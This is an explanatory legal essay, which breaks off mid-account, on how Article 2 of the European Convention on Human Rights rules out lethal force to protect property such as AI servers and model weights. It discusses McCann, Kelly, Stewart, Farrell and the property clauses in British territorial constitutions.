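# Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights and lethal force to protect property, including AI model weights and hardware

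## The text of Article 2 and the place of property in it

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. The Convention is a treaty among the member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation that is older than the European Union and has more members. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides complaints that a state has broken the Convention. Until the late 1990s, the European Commission of Human Rights examined complaints before the Court did, and some of the rules on lethal force began in the Commission's decisions.

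Article 2 permits potentially lethal force in only a few situations, and stopping a theft is not one of them. A guard in Europe therefore cannot lawfully shoot a thief when only the goods are at stake. Most of the difficulty arises because real thefts usually involve more than the goods. The thief may have a gun, drive at the guard, or be someone the police may lawfully arrest, and each of these facts can bring the case under a ground that Article 2 does recognise.

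Some of the AI industry's goods at issue here are ordinary physical objects, namely the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the servers that house the chips. A server with eight such chips can cost several hundred thousand dollars and weighs well over 100 kilograms, so thieves need time, several people and a vehicle. If they get away with it, the owner no longer has the machine, just as with a stolen car.

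Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough hardware. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief may carry the drive out or send the file over a network, which takes less than a quarter of an hour at ten gigabits per second. If the file is sent over a network, there may be nobody on the premises to stop. Either way, the owner usually still has the original but loses control over who else has the model, and stopping one person does not restore that control if another copy has already left. National laws differ on whether copying a file counts as theft or as some other crime, but the difference matters little for Article 2, since theft is not a ground for lethal force either.

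### The three grounds

Article 2(1) opens with a duty on the state: "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." It then forbids intentional killing, except to carry out a death sentence passed by a court. Later protocols to the Convention have abolished the death penalty in the states that accepted them, so the exception now has little effect.

Article 2(2) sets out when a death from the use of force is not a breach. The force must have been "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of these purposes:

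- (a) "in defence of any person from unlawful violence" (the defence-of-persons ground);
- (b) making a lawful arrest, or preventing the escape of someone already in lawful detention (the arrest ground);
- (c) quelling a riot or insurrection, by action that is itself lawful.

In *Kelly v. the United Kingdom* (1993), the European Commission of Human Rights said that the list of grounds in Article 2 is exhaustive and must be read narrowly. The case concerned soldiers who shot the driver of a stolen car in Belfast. The British courts had justified the shooting as "the prevention of crime", but the Commission noted that Article 2 contains no such justification and decided the case on the arrest ground instead. If preventing crime is not a permitted aim, preventing theft can hardly be one.

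The European Court of Human Rights also reads Article 2's list of exceptions strictly. Its *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a case-law digest that the Court's Registry prepares and that does not bind the judges, bases this strict reading on the article's place among the most fundamental in the Convention. A government cannot avoid these limits by declaring an emergency. Article 15 lets states suspend many Convention rights in a crisis, but they can suspend the right to life only for deaths from lawful acts of war.

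Other parts of the Convention make it hard to read the defence of property into Article 2. Article 8, on private life, allows limits for the prevention of crime and for the protection of the rights of others, and a lawyer could easily fit the defence of property under either heading, but Article 2 contains neither. The original Convention of 1950 did not protect property, and the First Protocol added the right to the peaceful enjoyment of possessions in 1952. Korff (2006) points out in *The right to life*, a Council of Europe handbook for judges and lawyers, that this right expressly extends to companies, whereas "life" in Article 2 means only human life. A firm that owns a data centre therefore has a Convention right in its servers, which gives it a claim to protection by the law but does not add a fourth ground to the three in Article 2(2).

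### Whether the drafters considered property

It is hard to tell whether the drafters of Article 2 discussed property. The published record of the Convention's drafting, the European Court of Human Rights' *Official Version of the Travaux Preparatoires*, runs to eight volumes. The Court's Registry also wrote working papers on the drafting history of most Convention rights, but it wrote none on Article 2. The index of those papers, the Court's *Travaux préparatoires de la Convention*, has only the entry "non-existant" for that article.

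Property did come up at the United Nations, which was drafting its own human rights covenant in the same months as the Convention. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary record of the 140th meeting* (1950) covers a debate of 30 March 1950 on a British draft that listed exceptions to the right to life. (This Commission was separate from the one in Strasbourg.) The British list resembled Article 2(2). One sub-paragraph contained the words "any person" and "unlawful violence", and delegates treated lawful arrest as another heading. The United States had circulated a paper of cases that the list seemed to omit, including arson, burglary and other interference with property.

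The British delegate, Hoare, replied that the list already covered the property cases. Burglary and arson were crimes, he said, so force against those committing them fell under lawful arrest, and the remaining cases fell under arrest or the defence of persons. His delegation had left out a sub-paragraph on property because, in British experience, it was unnecessary, but he was willing to add one if others wanted it.

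A guard's lawyer could point out that a government that promoted such a list believed it left room for force against burglars, and thought a property clause redundant rather than wrong. But Hoare relied on arrest and the defence of persons to justify that force. He did not argue that the value of the goods could justify a death, and he accepted that a separate clause on property was something the drafters would have to add. The Convention has no such clause. Hoare was also speaking for one government about a different treaty, so his remarks are at best indirect evidence of what the European drafters meant. They mainly show that property could come back into Article 2, if at all, only through the arrest ground.

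Other delegates disliked the idea of a list. The UN Commission on Human Rights recorded Eleanor Roosevelt's objection, for the United States, that an article in the British form seemed meant more to authorise killing than to safeguard life. Mehta, for India, wanted no list unless it could be exhaustive, which she thought impossible. Mendez, for the Philippines, warned that any list would exclude whatever it did not mention. The UN covenant adopted Roosevelt's preferred wording, a ban on "arbitrarily" depriving anyone of life, which leaves courts to decide what is arbitrary. The European Convention has a list, and so excludes whatever the list does not mention.

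### Absolute necessity and strict proportionality

Even when a guard uses force on one of the three grounds, it must also be absolutely necessary for that purpose, which is a harder condition to meet. Articles 8 to 11, which cover private life, religion, expression and assembly, allow restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society", and states often have some leeway in judging what that requires. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a 1995 case about the shooting of three IRA members in Gibraltar, the European Court of Human Rights held that "absolutely" demands a "stricter and more compelling test" than that.

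Much of that test comes from the European Commission of Human Rights' decision in *Stewart v. the United Kingdom* (1984). During a riot in Belfast, a soldier fired a plastic bullet that hit Brian Stewart, a boy of 13, in the head and killed him. According to *Cable briefs*, a July 1984 news item reproduced by Papers Past, his mother, Kathleen Stewart, sued the Ministry of Defence, lost, lost again on appeal, and then took the case to Strasbourg, where the Commission rejected it as inadmissible. In a parliamentary answer that autumn, a British minister welcomed the finding that the use of plastic bullets to quell the riot was compatible with the Convention (Hansard, *HC Deb 31 October 1984 vol 65 cc1069-70W*, 1984).

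The proportionality test comes from *Stewart*, a case the state won on the riot ground and which involved a weapon less deadly than a rifle. The Commission later applied the test outside that setting in *Kelly*, and the Court cited it in *McCann*. *Excessive use of force by the law enforcement officials* (Maric, 2018) presents *Stewart* as the case that established proportionality for the right to life.

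The Commission's formula is that the force must be "strictly proportionate to the achievement of the permitted purpose". To decide whether it was, one looks at all the circumstances, and in particular at three factors:

- the nature of the aim;
- the dangers to life and limb in the situation;
- the degree of risk that the force will kill.

If a guard finds two men loading servers into a van, saving the servers is not a permitted aim under Article 2. At best, the guard's aim is to arrest the men. The more likely the force is to kill, the graver the danger from the men has to be. That danger is close to nil if they are unarmed and walking away, and high if one of them drives the van at the guard's colleague, in which case the guard can also rely on the defence-of-persons ground. Grabbing a man by the collar carries very little risk of killing him, while firing a rifle at a driver carries a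 great deal.

The price of the servers is not weighed directly against a life, though it might affect how serious the crime is, and so how much the arrest matters.

### Force that the thief survives

Article 2 also covers unintended deaths. The British minister called Brian Stewart's death accidental, but the Commission still assessed it under Article 2(2). Hoare had similarly explained that the sub-paragraph he was defending in his UN draft did not authorise the taking of life, but dealt with action from which death might result. A guard's claim that he only meant to stop someone therefore does not take the case outside Article 2.

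Force by state agents can breach Article 2 even if the victim survives. The European Court of Human Rights held this in *Makaratzis v. Greece* (2004), which concerned a driver whom police shot at during a car chase. The Court limits such findings to exceptional circumstances. The conduct must by its nature put the person's life at serious risk, and the judges consider the degree and type of force and the injuries. Lesser violence by state agents falls under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

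The Court takes a similar approach when the attacker is a private person. It has examined complaints even from people who escaped unhurt, if the threat to their lives was serious enough. In a 2020 case against Azerbaijan and Hungary, the attacker had threatened to kill the applicant while trying to break down his door with an axe.

Whether Article 2 applies to a guard's use of force probably depends more on the kind of force than on the outcome. Shooting a fleeing man in the shoulder is likely to engage Article 2, because the shot could easily have killed him. A broken wrist in a struggle over a hard drive is unlikely to do so.

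### Who answers for the shot

The Convention binds states, which undertake in Article 1 to secure its rights to "everyone within their jurisdiction". Complaints to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg can be brought only against states. If a thief is shot dead, his family can bring a case there against a state such as Romania or France, but not against the person who shot him.

When a state agent, such as a police officer or soldier on duty, fires at someone, the act counts as the state's own, and the Court asks directly whether the force was absolutely necessary. A private guard's act normally does not count as the state's, but the state still has a positive duty to protect life by law. Korff explains that this duty requires rules that give the right to life real protection to the Convention's standard and that are accessible, reasonably precise and foreseeable in their effect.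 A state whose law let shopkeepers shoot shoplifters would breach it. How much further the duty goes for householders, shopkeepers and hired guards is less clear, and two events in 2013, one in England and one in Nice, tested its limits.

Article 2 also requires states to investigate killings. Korff quotes the Court's reasoning in *McCann* that a ban on arbitrary killing by state agents would be ineffective in practice without a procedure for reviewing whether they had used lethal force lawfully. A state can therefore lose a case over a poor investigation even when nobody can show that the killing itself was unlawful.

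The Court decides whether a state has violated Article 2 and can order it to pay compensation. Only a national criminal court can convict and imprison the shooter, and it applies national law, with that law's own defences and standard of proof. The two courts can therefore reach different results. A jury may acquit an officer who honestly misread the danger, while the Court finds that the state violated Article 2 because it planned the operation badly or gave its police too loose a rule on firearms. A national court may also convict a private guard of murder when the state has not violated Article 2, because the state had a proper law and enforced it.

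If Article 2 comes up after a guard shoots a thief, it will usually be in a national court rather than the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. According to Korff, the Convention is formally part of domestic law in most member states and overrides ordinary legislation in many, so judges there must follow the Strasbourg Court's interpretation. In the United Kingdom, the Human Rights Act 1998 reproduces the text of Article 2 and lets people ask a court to declare a statute incompatible with it. The claimant in *Collins v The Secretary of State for Justice* (2016) sought such a declaration against a statute that gave householders a wider defence for using force against intruders. The guard's defence will come from national rules on self-defence and arrest, but Article 2 limits how generous those rules may be.

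## Gibraltar, 1988: the meaning of "absolutely necessary"

In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the Court found for the first time that a state had broken Article 2. British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), an armed group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, because they thought the three were about to set off a bomb. Although the case did not involve theft, it matters for thefts because it settled how the Court treats a shooter who misread the danger, and it made the state answerable for a badly planned operation even when the shooter did nothing wrong. The Court also had to compare Article 2 with Gibraltar's constitution, which expressly allowed force "for the defence of property".

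### The operation

By early 1988, the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities knew that the IRA was planning an attack in Gibraltar, a British territory on Spain's southern coast. The likely target was the area where a regiment assembled every Tuesday for the changing of the guard. The British government sent soldiers from the Special Air Service (SAS), an army special-forces unit, to help the local police arrest the suspects. The soldiers' written rules allowed them to fire on a person only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that person was endangering life or about to do so, and only if they had no other way to prevent it.

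At a midnight briefing before Sunday 6 March, the security services told soldiers and police that three people would bring a car bomb into Gibraltar for the ceremony on Tuesday 8 March. One was Daniel McCann, who had a conviction for possessing explosives, and another was Sean Savage, an expert bomb-maker. The third turned out to be Mairead Farrell, who had received a 14-year sentence for causing explosions. The security services said all three would almost certainly be armed and might detonate the bomb if cornered.

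The intelligence officers thought the bomb was more likely to be set off by remote control than by a timer. An IRA timer bomb had recently killed many civilians at Enniskillen, in Northern Ireland, and the officers believed the group wanted to avoid a repeat. According to the facts accepted by the European Court of Human Rights, most of the police who attended remembered hearing about both kinds of device. The soldiers remembered only a "button job", a bomb that someone could set off by pressing a button.

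On the Sunday, Savage parked a white Renault in the assembly area around 12.45. McCann and Farrell walked over the border at about 14.30, and twenty minutes later all three were together, looking at the car. After they left, a bomb-disposal adviser known as Soldier G inspected the outside of the car for less than two minutes. He noticed a rusty aerial on a fairly new car and reported a "suspect car bomb", meaning that he could not rule one out. The four soldiers on the street later testified that their commander had told them there definitely was a bomb. At 15.40 the police commissioner signed a form handing the arrest to the military.

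The soldiers followed in pairs, in civilian clothes. McCann looked back and seemed to recognise Soldier A as a threat. Soldier A drew his pistol, McCann's hand moved across his body, and Soldier A, thinking McCann was reaching for the button, shot him in the back. Soldier A then shot Farrell, who had grabbed for her handbag, and Soldier B fired at both of them. Seconds later, a short distance away, Savage spun round, his hand went down towards his hip or pocket, and Soldiers C and D opened fire on him. The four soldiers fired 27 shots in total. They admitted shooting to kill, because a wounded person could still press a button.

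None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the Renault. A key in Farrell's handbag led the Spanish police to one hire car and then to another, in a basement car park in Marbella. The second car held 64 kilograms of Semtex, a plastic explosive, with 200 rounds of ammunition packed around it and two timers that had not yet been connected. The intelligence had correctly identified the people, the target and the plan to use a car bomb, but nearly all the information that led the soldiers to shoot was wrong.

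A Gibraltar inquest jury heard 79 witnesses over 19 days and decided, by nine to two, that the killings were lawful. The families then sued the Ministry of Defence in Northern Ireland, but the Foreign Secretary issued certificates that barred the claims. The families took the case to Strasbourg.

### The soldiers' mistake

The British government relied only on the defence-of-persons ground. It did not argue that the soldiers had needed to kill to make an arrest, although arrest was the purpose of the operation. Since there was no bomb, nobody in Gibraltar had needed defending that afternoon. So the judges had to decide whether Article 2 concerns the danger as it was or as it looked to the person who fired.

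In paragraph 200 of the judgment, the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 2 can excuse force if the person who used it honestly believed, for good reasons, that it was necessary, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. The Court reasoned that a stricter rule would place an unrealistic burden on police and soldiers and might endanger their lives or other people's. The soldiers had good reasons for their belief because their superiors had briefed them that there was a bomb, that any of the three suspects might be able to set it off, and that the suspects would probably do so if challenged. The Court therefore found that the soldiers' own actions did not breach Article 2, and the judges who dissented on other points agreed.

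The European Commission of Human Rights had already reached the same result in its 1994 report on the case, *McCann, Farrell and Savage v. the United Kingdom*. One of its members, Loucaides, rejected the rule. He argued that Article 2 permits force in defence of a person, and here there was no person to defend. An honest mistake might clear a soldier of a crime, he argued, but the state's responsibility under the Convention should depend on what had really happened. He would have made an exception only where the victim caused the mistake, for example by threatening the police with a fake grenade.

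Loucaides had a fair point. The worry about burdening individual officers is weaker in Strasbourg than in a criminal court, because nobody goes to prison when a state loses there. Liddy, another dissenting member of the Commission, also saw a risk that a government might escape responsibility for a series of careless acts if a soldier can blame his briefing and the officer who briefed him can blame someone else's report. The Court kept the honest belief rule, but dealt with part of this problem by asking how the soldiers had come to be mistaken.

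When someone uses force against a thief, the rule covers a mistaken belief in facts that, if true, would bring the case within Article 2(2). Suppose a police officer surprises a burglar in a server room, and the burglar pulls out a torch that the officer, for good reasons, takes for a pistol. The officer can rely on the rule because defending himself from a gunman is a permitted aim. He cannot rely on it if he sees that the man is unarmed and shoots because he sincerely believes the law lets him protect the servers. The Court tied the rule to force used for one of the purposes in Article 2(2), and protecting servers is not among them.

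It is harder to say how good the reasons must be. The Court returned to that question in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), which concerned a man London police mistook for a suicide bomber.

### The state's mistakes

The European Court of Human Rights cleared the soldiers, but it also held that the authorities had to plan and control the operation so as to minimize the use of lethal force. It found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had not done so.

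The majority first considered the decision to let the three suspects cross the border into Gibraltar. The authorities had their photographs, names and aliases, and had a surveillance team and an arrest group close by. But they planned to wait until all three were in Gibraltar and had parked a car they meant to leave there, which would provide evidence for a trial. The government argued that an earlier arrest might have failed for lack of evidence, leaving the IRA forewarned and able to try again. The Court answered that the danger to the people of Gibraltar outweighed the risk of a failed prosecution. It did not believe that the authorities knew the car held no bomb, so it found that letting the car into the town was a "serious miscalculation".

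The Court next considered the intelligence in the briefing, which had assumed that the IRA would not send an empty car ahead to reserve a parking space, that the bomb would work by radio and a single button, and that the suspects would be armed and would probably set it off if challenged. All of these assumptions were wrong. The Court accepted that each was a possible guess given limited information, but thought the authorities had made too little allowance for other possibilities. The attack was not due for two days, so the three might have been on a reconnaissance trip. They were also unlikely to have a transmitter ready to set off the bomb as they strolled towards the border. An expert at the inquest had explained that such a device normally needed two switches turned on before the button would work, and that leaving them on could drain the batteries or set off the bomb by accident.

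The authorities did not tell the soldiers about these doubts. The Court found that they had passed on "a series of working hypotheses" to the soldiers as certainties, which made the use of lethal force almost unavoidable.

The soldiers' training made this worse, because they had been taught that once they opened fire, they should keep shooting until the suspect was dead. The Court said the authorities therefore had to take the greatest care over what they told the soldiers. It was also unclear whether the soldiers had been taught to consider wounding a suspect instead, partly because government secrecy certificates had limited what the inquest could ask about their training. The Court contrasted their training with the written guide for police in the same operation, which required each officer to decide for himself whether to fire, based on the conditions at the time.

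The nine dissenters included the Court's president, Ryssdal, and the British judge, Sir John Freeland. They thought the majority was judging with hindsight:

- Stopping the suspects at the border might have meant releasing them for lack of evidence, with the IRA now on its guard.
- A military adviser had testified that, according to the intelligence, the reconnaissance was already complete.
- The families' own expert accepted that someone could set up a transmitter to work at the press of one button.
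- Telling the soldiers that the bomb was only suspected would have changed nothing, since they would have had to act on the risk either way.
- Shooting to wound would have been dangerous, because a wounded suspect might still press a button.

The dissenters also stressed the role of chance. After the handover to the military, the police had recalled a patrol car to have transport ready, but nobody meant it to pass the suspects. Its crew, stuck in traffic, switched on the siren just as the soldiers closed in, and the sound may have made McCann and Farrell turn. Without the siren, the dissenters thought, the soldiers might well have arrested all three suspects without firing a shot.

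The European Commission of Human Rights had also found no violation, by 11 votes to 6. Much as the Court did later, it asked whether the authorities had carelessly missed steps that could have spared the suspects without endangering anyone else. It distinguished *Kelly*, where the car had come upon the soldiers without warning, from Gibraltar, where the authorities had months to prepare. But it accepted the authorities' assessments. It reasoned that once there was a risk of a bomb, the soldiers had to act on it, whether an explosion was merely possible or highly likely.

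That last step is hard to accept. The Commission's own test of strict proportionality requires weighing the dangers in the situation, and a barely possible danger is surely smaller than a nearly certain one. The likelihood of an explosion also affects how much time there is to try something else. The Commission's dissenting members had practical objections too. Trechsel pointed out that Savage had presumably heard the shots that killed the others but had not set anything off, which strongly suggested that he had nothing to set off. Liddy put the government's sample transmitter, 18 centimetres long not counting the aerial, in the pocket of a rather heavy jacket and found that it stuck out and dragged the pocket down. She asked why the many plain-clothes officers nearby had not surrounded the suspects and pinned their arms. She also noted that the soldiers had shown no concern that one of their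 27 bullets, or a falling body, might press the button.

Across the Commission and the Court, 20 of the 36 people who voted found no breach, and 16 found one. The case was very close on its facts, but nearly all of the disagreement was about the evidence. The Commission's majority and the Court's dissenters both examined whether the planning had been careful enough. Neither group claimed that the state's responsibility ended once the soldiers had acted in good faith. The planning rule therefore has firmer support than the Court's ten-to-nine vote suggests.

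In a theft, the rule matters most when the police know in advance that the thieves are coming. They may be tempted to let the theft begin to catch the thieves in the act, which is roughly the choice the authorities made at the Gibraltar border. If they then post armed officers inside and give them alarming, unchecked information about the gang, the state may breach Article 2 even if the officer who fires honestly believes his life is in danger. The Court later applied the rule to an expected theft in a Romanian case.

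The Court refused to award the families damages because the three had been intending to plant a bomb in Gibraltar. It ordered the United Kingdom to pay only the families' costs in Strasbourg, £38,700 less the legal aid they had received. The three kept the protection of Article 2 even though they were preparing to bomb a parade, so someone stealing a server keeps it too.

### Force "for the defence of property" in Gibraltar's constitution

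The soldiers were also subject to Gibraltar's own law. The *Gibraltar Constitution Order 1969* contains a right to life built much like Article 2. It bans intentional killing except to carry out a court's sentence, then lists the purposes for which a death from the use of force is not a breach. The list includes the Convention's three grounds and adds force used to prevent a criminal offence and force used "for the defence of property", which comes directly after the defence of persons. The standard is also looser, since the force need only be "reasonably justifiable".

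This clause protects force only "to such extent and in such circumstances as are permitted by law". The ordinary law therefore still applied, and it was stricter than the rest of the clause, which seems on its own to let a guard shoot a thief on two separate grounds. The European Court of Human Rights quoted an 1879 Royal Commission's summary of the common law, which English judges had built up case by case. A man could defend his property against illegal violence only if gentler means would not work and the harm he did was not out of proportion to the harm he prevented. In the 1970s a Northern Ireland judge, Lord Justice McGonigal, turned these conditions into a two-part test, which would be hard to pass after killing someone over a stolen car. Still, the common law let a court weigh the life against the car, whereas under Article 2 protecting the car cannot justify the killing at all.

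The families argued that Gibraltar's law itself breached Article 2 because it was too vague and did not require absolute necessity. The Court rejected this argument in paragraphs 151 to 155. It said that states do not have to copy the Convention into their national law, and that it does not review laws in the abstract. It found the two texts similar, except that Gibraltar's said "reasonably justifiable" where Article 2 said "absolutely necessary". The government claimed that the national courts applied their test so strictly that there was no significant difference. The Court did not decide whether this was true, because either way it considered the gap between the two standards too small to amount to a violation "on this ground alone". The nine dissenters agreed on this point.

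The Court's comparison of the texts covered the standard of necessity but left out another obvious difference, the two extra grounds in Gibraltar's list, even though paragraph 133 of the judgment quotes both. A lawyer defending a shopkeeper or a guard could try to use this omission, because the Court had read a constitution that allowed force to defend property and found no breach.

But the Court did not decide that a state may kill to protect property. It compared how necessary the force had to be, not which purposes could justify it. It had no reason to consider purposes, because nobody in Gibraltar had fired to save property and the government had relied only on the defence of persons. The rules given to the soldiers and police did not allow shooting to protect property either, and the Court was satisfied that those rules reflected the substance of the Convention's standard. If a person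 was placing explosives in or near a building or vehicle, for example, the rules allowed officers to fire only if the explosion would endanger life or cause serious injury and there was no other way to protect the people at risk.

In *McCann*, the European Court of Human Rights noted that the inquest jury had considered whether the killings were reasonably justified, not whether they were absolutely necessary. The Court then applied Article 2 itself and found a violation, although the Gibraltar jury had found the killings lawful. If a state agent killed a thief and a local court acquitted him under the property clause, the Court would presumably examine that killing directly as well. The state would then be in a worse position than the United Kingdom was in *McCann*, because the soldiers there at least had a permitted aim. The European Commission of Human Rights had similarly said that only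 the facts of a particular case could show whether a test of reasonable necessity had allowed a killing that the Convention forbids.

So a state does not automatically breach Article 2 if its constitution sets a looser test than the Convention's, at least if its courts and firearms rules keep the use of force within narrow limits. The Court did not address in *McCann* a law that lets people kill for property without weighing the harm.

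### Other constitutions with a property clause

Britain used Gibraltar's wording in the constitutions of several of its territories, all built on the same pattern as Article 2. An early example, vLex's *Gambia (Constitution) (Amendment) Order in Council 1963* (1963), allows reasonably justifiable force "for the defence of any person from violence or for the defence of property". The same words appear in the Government of Anguilla's *Anguilla Constitution Order 1982* (1982) and in *The Constitution of the Turks and Caicos Islands* of 1988. The constitution of Saint Kitts and Nevis, an independent Caribbean state outside the Convention, also contains them, as published in the Nevis Island Administration's *Constitution*.

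Even under these clauses, other laws limited the force property owners could use. The Gambian text preserved any liability under those laws, so a person who killed a burglar could still face trial. Later clauses, like Gibraltar's, covered only force that the ordinary law permitted.

In 1950 the British delegate Hoare called a property clause unnecessary, yet Britain put one in the constitutions it made later. The officials who drafted them may have agreed with Hoare and only wanted to avoid doubt, or they may have come to think that the shorter list left property out. Either way, they listed property separately. This makes it difficult to argue that "defence of any person from unlawful violence" in Article 2 implicitly includes the defence of goods, because the extra words in the Gambian and Gibraltar texts would then add nothing.

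These constitutions show that a drafter who wanted a property exception could add one in five words, which the states that wrote the Convention did not do. But the constitutions came later and from one government, so they cannot prove what the Convention's drafters intended in 1950. The rule that Article 2's list is exhaustive is a better reason for keeping property out of it.

Some newer British texts have dropped the exception for defending property. *The Constitution of St Helena, Ascension and Tristan da Cunha* (2009) and *The Montserrat Constitution Order 2010* both require force to be "no more than absolutely necessary" and allow it for the defence of persons, but don't mention property. Montserrat's list of permitted grounds also omits crime prevention. The right-to-life sections give no reason for the change. The dispute in *McCann* over "reasonably justifiable" may have contributed,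 since it showed that a killing could satisfy a local jury and still put the United Kingdom in breach of the Convention.

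## Newry, 1971, and Belfast, 1985: shooting to prevent a crime

Gibraltar's constitution allowed force to prevent a crime as well as to defend property. British law had a similar rule about crime in section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967, which lets a person use force that is "reasonable in the circumstances" to prevent a crime or make a lawful arrest. Northern Ireland had a near-identical provision, and courts there relied on it in two cases where soldiers killed people who turned out to be petty thieves rather than terrorists.

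This defence is wider than Article 2. It requires only that the force be reasonable, where Article 2 requires absolute necessity, and it allows force to prevent crime, which is not a purpose Article 2 permits. Because theft is a crime, anyone who shoots a thief to prevent it, whether a soldier or a shopkeeper, has a permitted purpose under section 3. The court need only decide whether the shooting was reasonable, and it may well decide that it was not.

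### The night safe in Newry

On the night of 23 October 1971, four soldiers lay on the roof of a Woolworths store in Newry, a town near the Irish border. The Army had intelligence that the IRA was about to attack a bank in the street below with a bomb or firebomb. The soldier in charge on the roof, known as Soldier A, later said he had not told his men exactly what their duties were or how he expected the attack to happen.

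Two barmen arrived to put their pub's takings into the bank's night safe, an opening in the wall for deposits after hours. Three men who had been drinking all day, Sean Ruddy (19), Robert Anderson and Thomas McLaughlin, got into a scuffle with them. Sean's brother Arthur described it as a half-hearted, spur-of-the-moment attempt to snatch some of the money (Ruddy 2011, *Statement by Arthur Ruddy on HET Report*).

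Soldier A watched for about ten seconds and decided that the three men were trying to put something into the night safe. He said he shouted "Halt", but none of the civilian witnesses the police interviewed had heard him. The men ran up the street towards the soldiers' position. Soldier A saw nothing in their hands. The soldiers shot all three unarmed men dead, Ruddy in the back.

These details come from a press release by Ruddy's family, published by the Pat Finucane Centre (2011), a human rights group in Northern Ireland. The family wanted to show that the killing was unlawful, but the release draws largely on the soldiers' evidence. Soldier B, who was on the same roof, told the inquest that he had seen a scuffle among five men, two of them carrying a bar's takings. He may have filled in some of those details afterwards. But if he could see a fight, someone on the roof could have thought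 of explanations other than a bomb.

### The widow's claim

McLaughlin's widow, Olive, who later took the name Farrell, sued the Ministry of Defence. She lost before a jury, which accepted that the soldiers had suspected the men of planting a bomb, but the Court of Appeal in Belfast ruled in her favour. One of the judges was Lord Justice McGonigal, whose two-part test for reasonable force the European Court of Human Rights later quoted in *McCann*. In a passage reproduced by the Pat Finucane Centre, he criticised the officer who had planned the operation for creating a situation that was likely to end in a shooting. He said the Army could have put soldiers at street level, or kept patrols close by, to arrest the men. It could also have used a loudhailer so that the men would know who was challenging them and from where, and might stop instead of running. He thought the Army had been careless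 about the three men's safety, even though he accepted that they were committing a robbery.

The ministry appealed, and in *Farrell (formerly McLaughlin) v Secretary of State for Defence* (1979) the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ruled in its favour. The court held that negligent planning by other people could not make the soldiers' force unreasonable and so remove their defence under section 3, because the "circumstances" in that section were those facing the soldiers when they fired. The widow could have made a separate claim for negligent planning, but her lawyers had not properly pleaded one.

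This is defensible as a rule about the soldiers. The European Court of Human Rights likewise cleared the soldiers in *McCann*, but it held the state responsible for the planning. In the Newry case, the House of Lords left McGonigal's criticisms unanswered, and the United Kingdom lost *McCann* 16 years later on very similar ones.

Olive Farrell took her case to Strasbourg, where the European Commission of Human Rights declared her complaint admissible in *Farrell v. the United Kingdom* (1982). This meant that the complaint deserved a full examination, not that Britain had broken Article 2. The decision also dealt with whether she had used all her domestic remedies, as applicants must. The Commission later cited it for the rule that a government claiming an applicant missed a remedy must prove that the remedy existed.

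The two sides reached a friendly settlement, which ends a Strasbourg case without a judgment, so there was never a ruling on the merits. Britain agreed to pay Farrell compensation. The Prime Minister's file on the negotiations became public in 2014, and *Ireland (European Commission of Human Rights: case of Farrell v. UK)* (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 2014) lists its main papers. In June 1983 the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, wrote to the Northern Ireland secretary, James Prior, about a settlement and how to negotiate it. The foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, joined the correspondence ten days later. By February 1984 they were discussing an opening offer, and the negotiations were still going on in July.

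The oldest paper in the file may explain why Britain preferred to pay. On 7 November 1979, the day after the House of Lords finished hearing the case, the Attorney General wrote to the defence secretary, Francis Pym, about the result and about the ministry's liability for negligently preparing an anti-terrorist operation. So the government knew the planning was a weak point even when it was winning. In Strasbourg, it might no longer have been able to rely on the gap in the widow's pleadings, and a ruling against Britain could have affected other shootings by soldiers in Northern Ireland. This explanation is an inference from the dates and subjects of the papers, but it fits what officials wrote about a similar case in 1993.

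A settlement sets no precedent. The Commission did not decide whether the soldiers' mistake was reasonable, whether the planning breached Article 2, or whether section 3 was too wide. Neither the family of a thief shot by police nor a government can cite *Farrell* as a ruling on whether such a shooting is lawful.

### What the later investigation found

The Historical Enquiries Team (HET), a police unit that re-examined deaths from the conflict in Northern Ireland, spent more than four years on the Newry killings. It reported in 2011 that the three men had become involved in "an unplanned crime" when and where the security forces expected an IRA attack. It called Ruddy's death a tragedy that should not have happened. All the soldiers involved in the shooting declined to make a statement, as did the major who had received the intelligence and run the operation.

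The HET also traced a company sergeant who said he had led an arrest team that night, and that other patrols were in the area but out of sight. Soldier A had said the nearest foot patrol was four or five minutes away. The sergeant's account matters under Article 2 because, if an arrest team was close enough to catch three men running up the street, it was not absolutely necessary to shoot them.

Arthur Ruddy said the report confirmed that soldiers had murdered his brother, but the findings the family published do not go that far. Irish Republican News openly sides with the family, yet the strongest criticism of the Army that its article *Deaths of three Newry nationalists 'a tragedy'* quotes from the HET is that there was a "question mark" over the Army's conduct. The family also argued that the shooting was unlawful because it broke the Yellow Card, the Army's written instructions on when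 soldiers in Northern Ireland could open fire. But the card was not law, so breaking it did not in itself make a killing illegal.

If the Commission had decided *Farrell*, the government would have struggled to rely on the defence of persons. The soldiers thought the men had been putting a bomb into the wall of a bank, and shooting them as they ran away would not have stopped it from exploding. On the remaining ground, arrest, the Commission would have had to ask whether anyone could have caught the men alive, a question McGonigal had already asked in Belfast.

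### The stolen car in Belfast

In *Kelly v. the United Kingdom* (1993), the Commission did rule on a killing that British courts had excused as crime prevention. On 18 January 1985, Paul Kelly, aged 17, was driving a stolen Ford Granada around Belfast with four other youths. They stopped near the home of a member of the security forces, and one of them tried to steal the car outside it. Someone noticed the attempt, and soldiers of the Ulster Defence Regiment, a locally recruited part of the British Army, heard over the radio that the Granada was stolen and where it had been.

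Around midnight, the Granada came to a roundabout where one group of soldiers was setting up a checkpoint. Kelly braked hard, reversed at speed and hit an Army Land Rover that had been following him. He then drove forward into a Cortina waiting at the checkpoint. The Cortina knocked one soldier over and pinned another against a second Land Rover. Both had only minor injuries. Another soldier had to dive out of the Granada's way, and one tried to break the driver's window with his rifle butt. Kelly hit the Cortina again, mounted the central reservation and got past.

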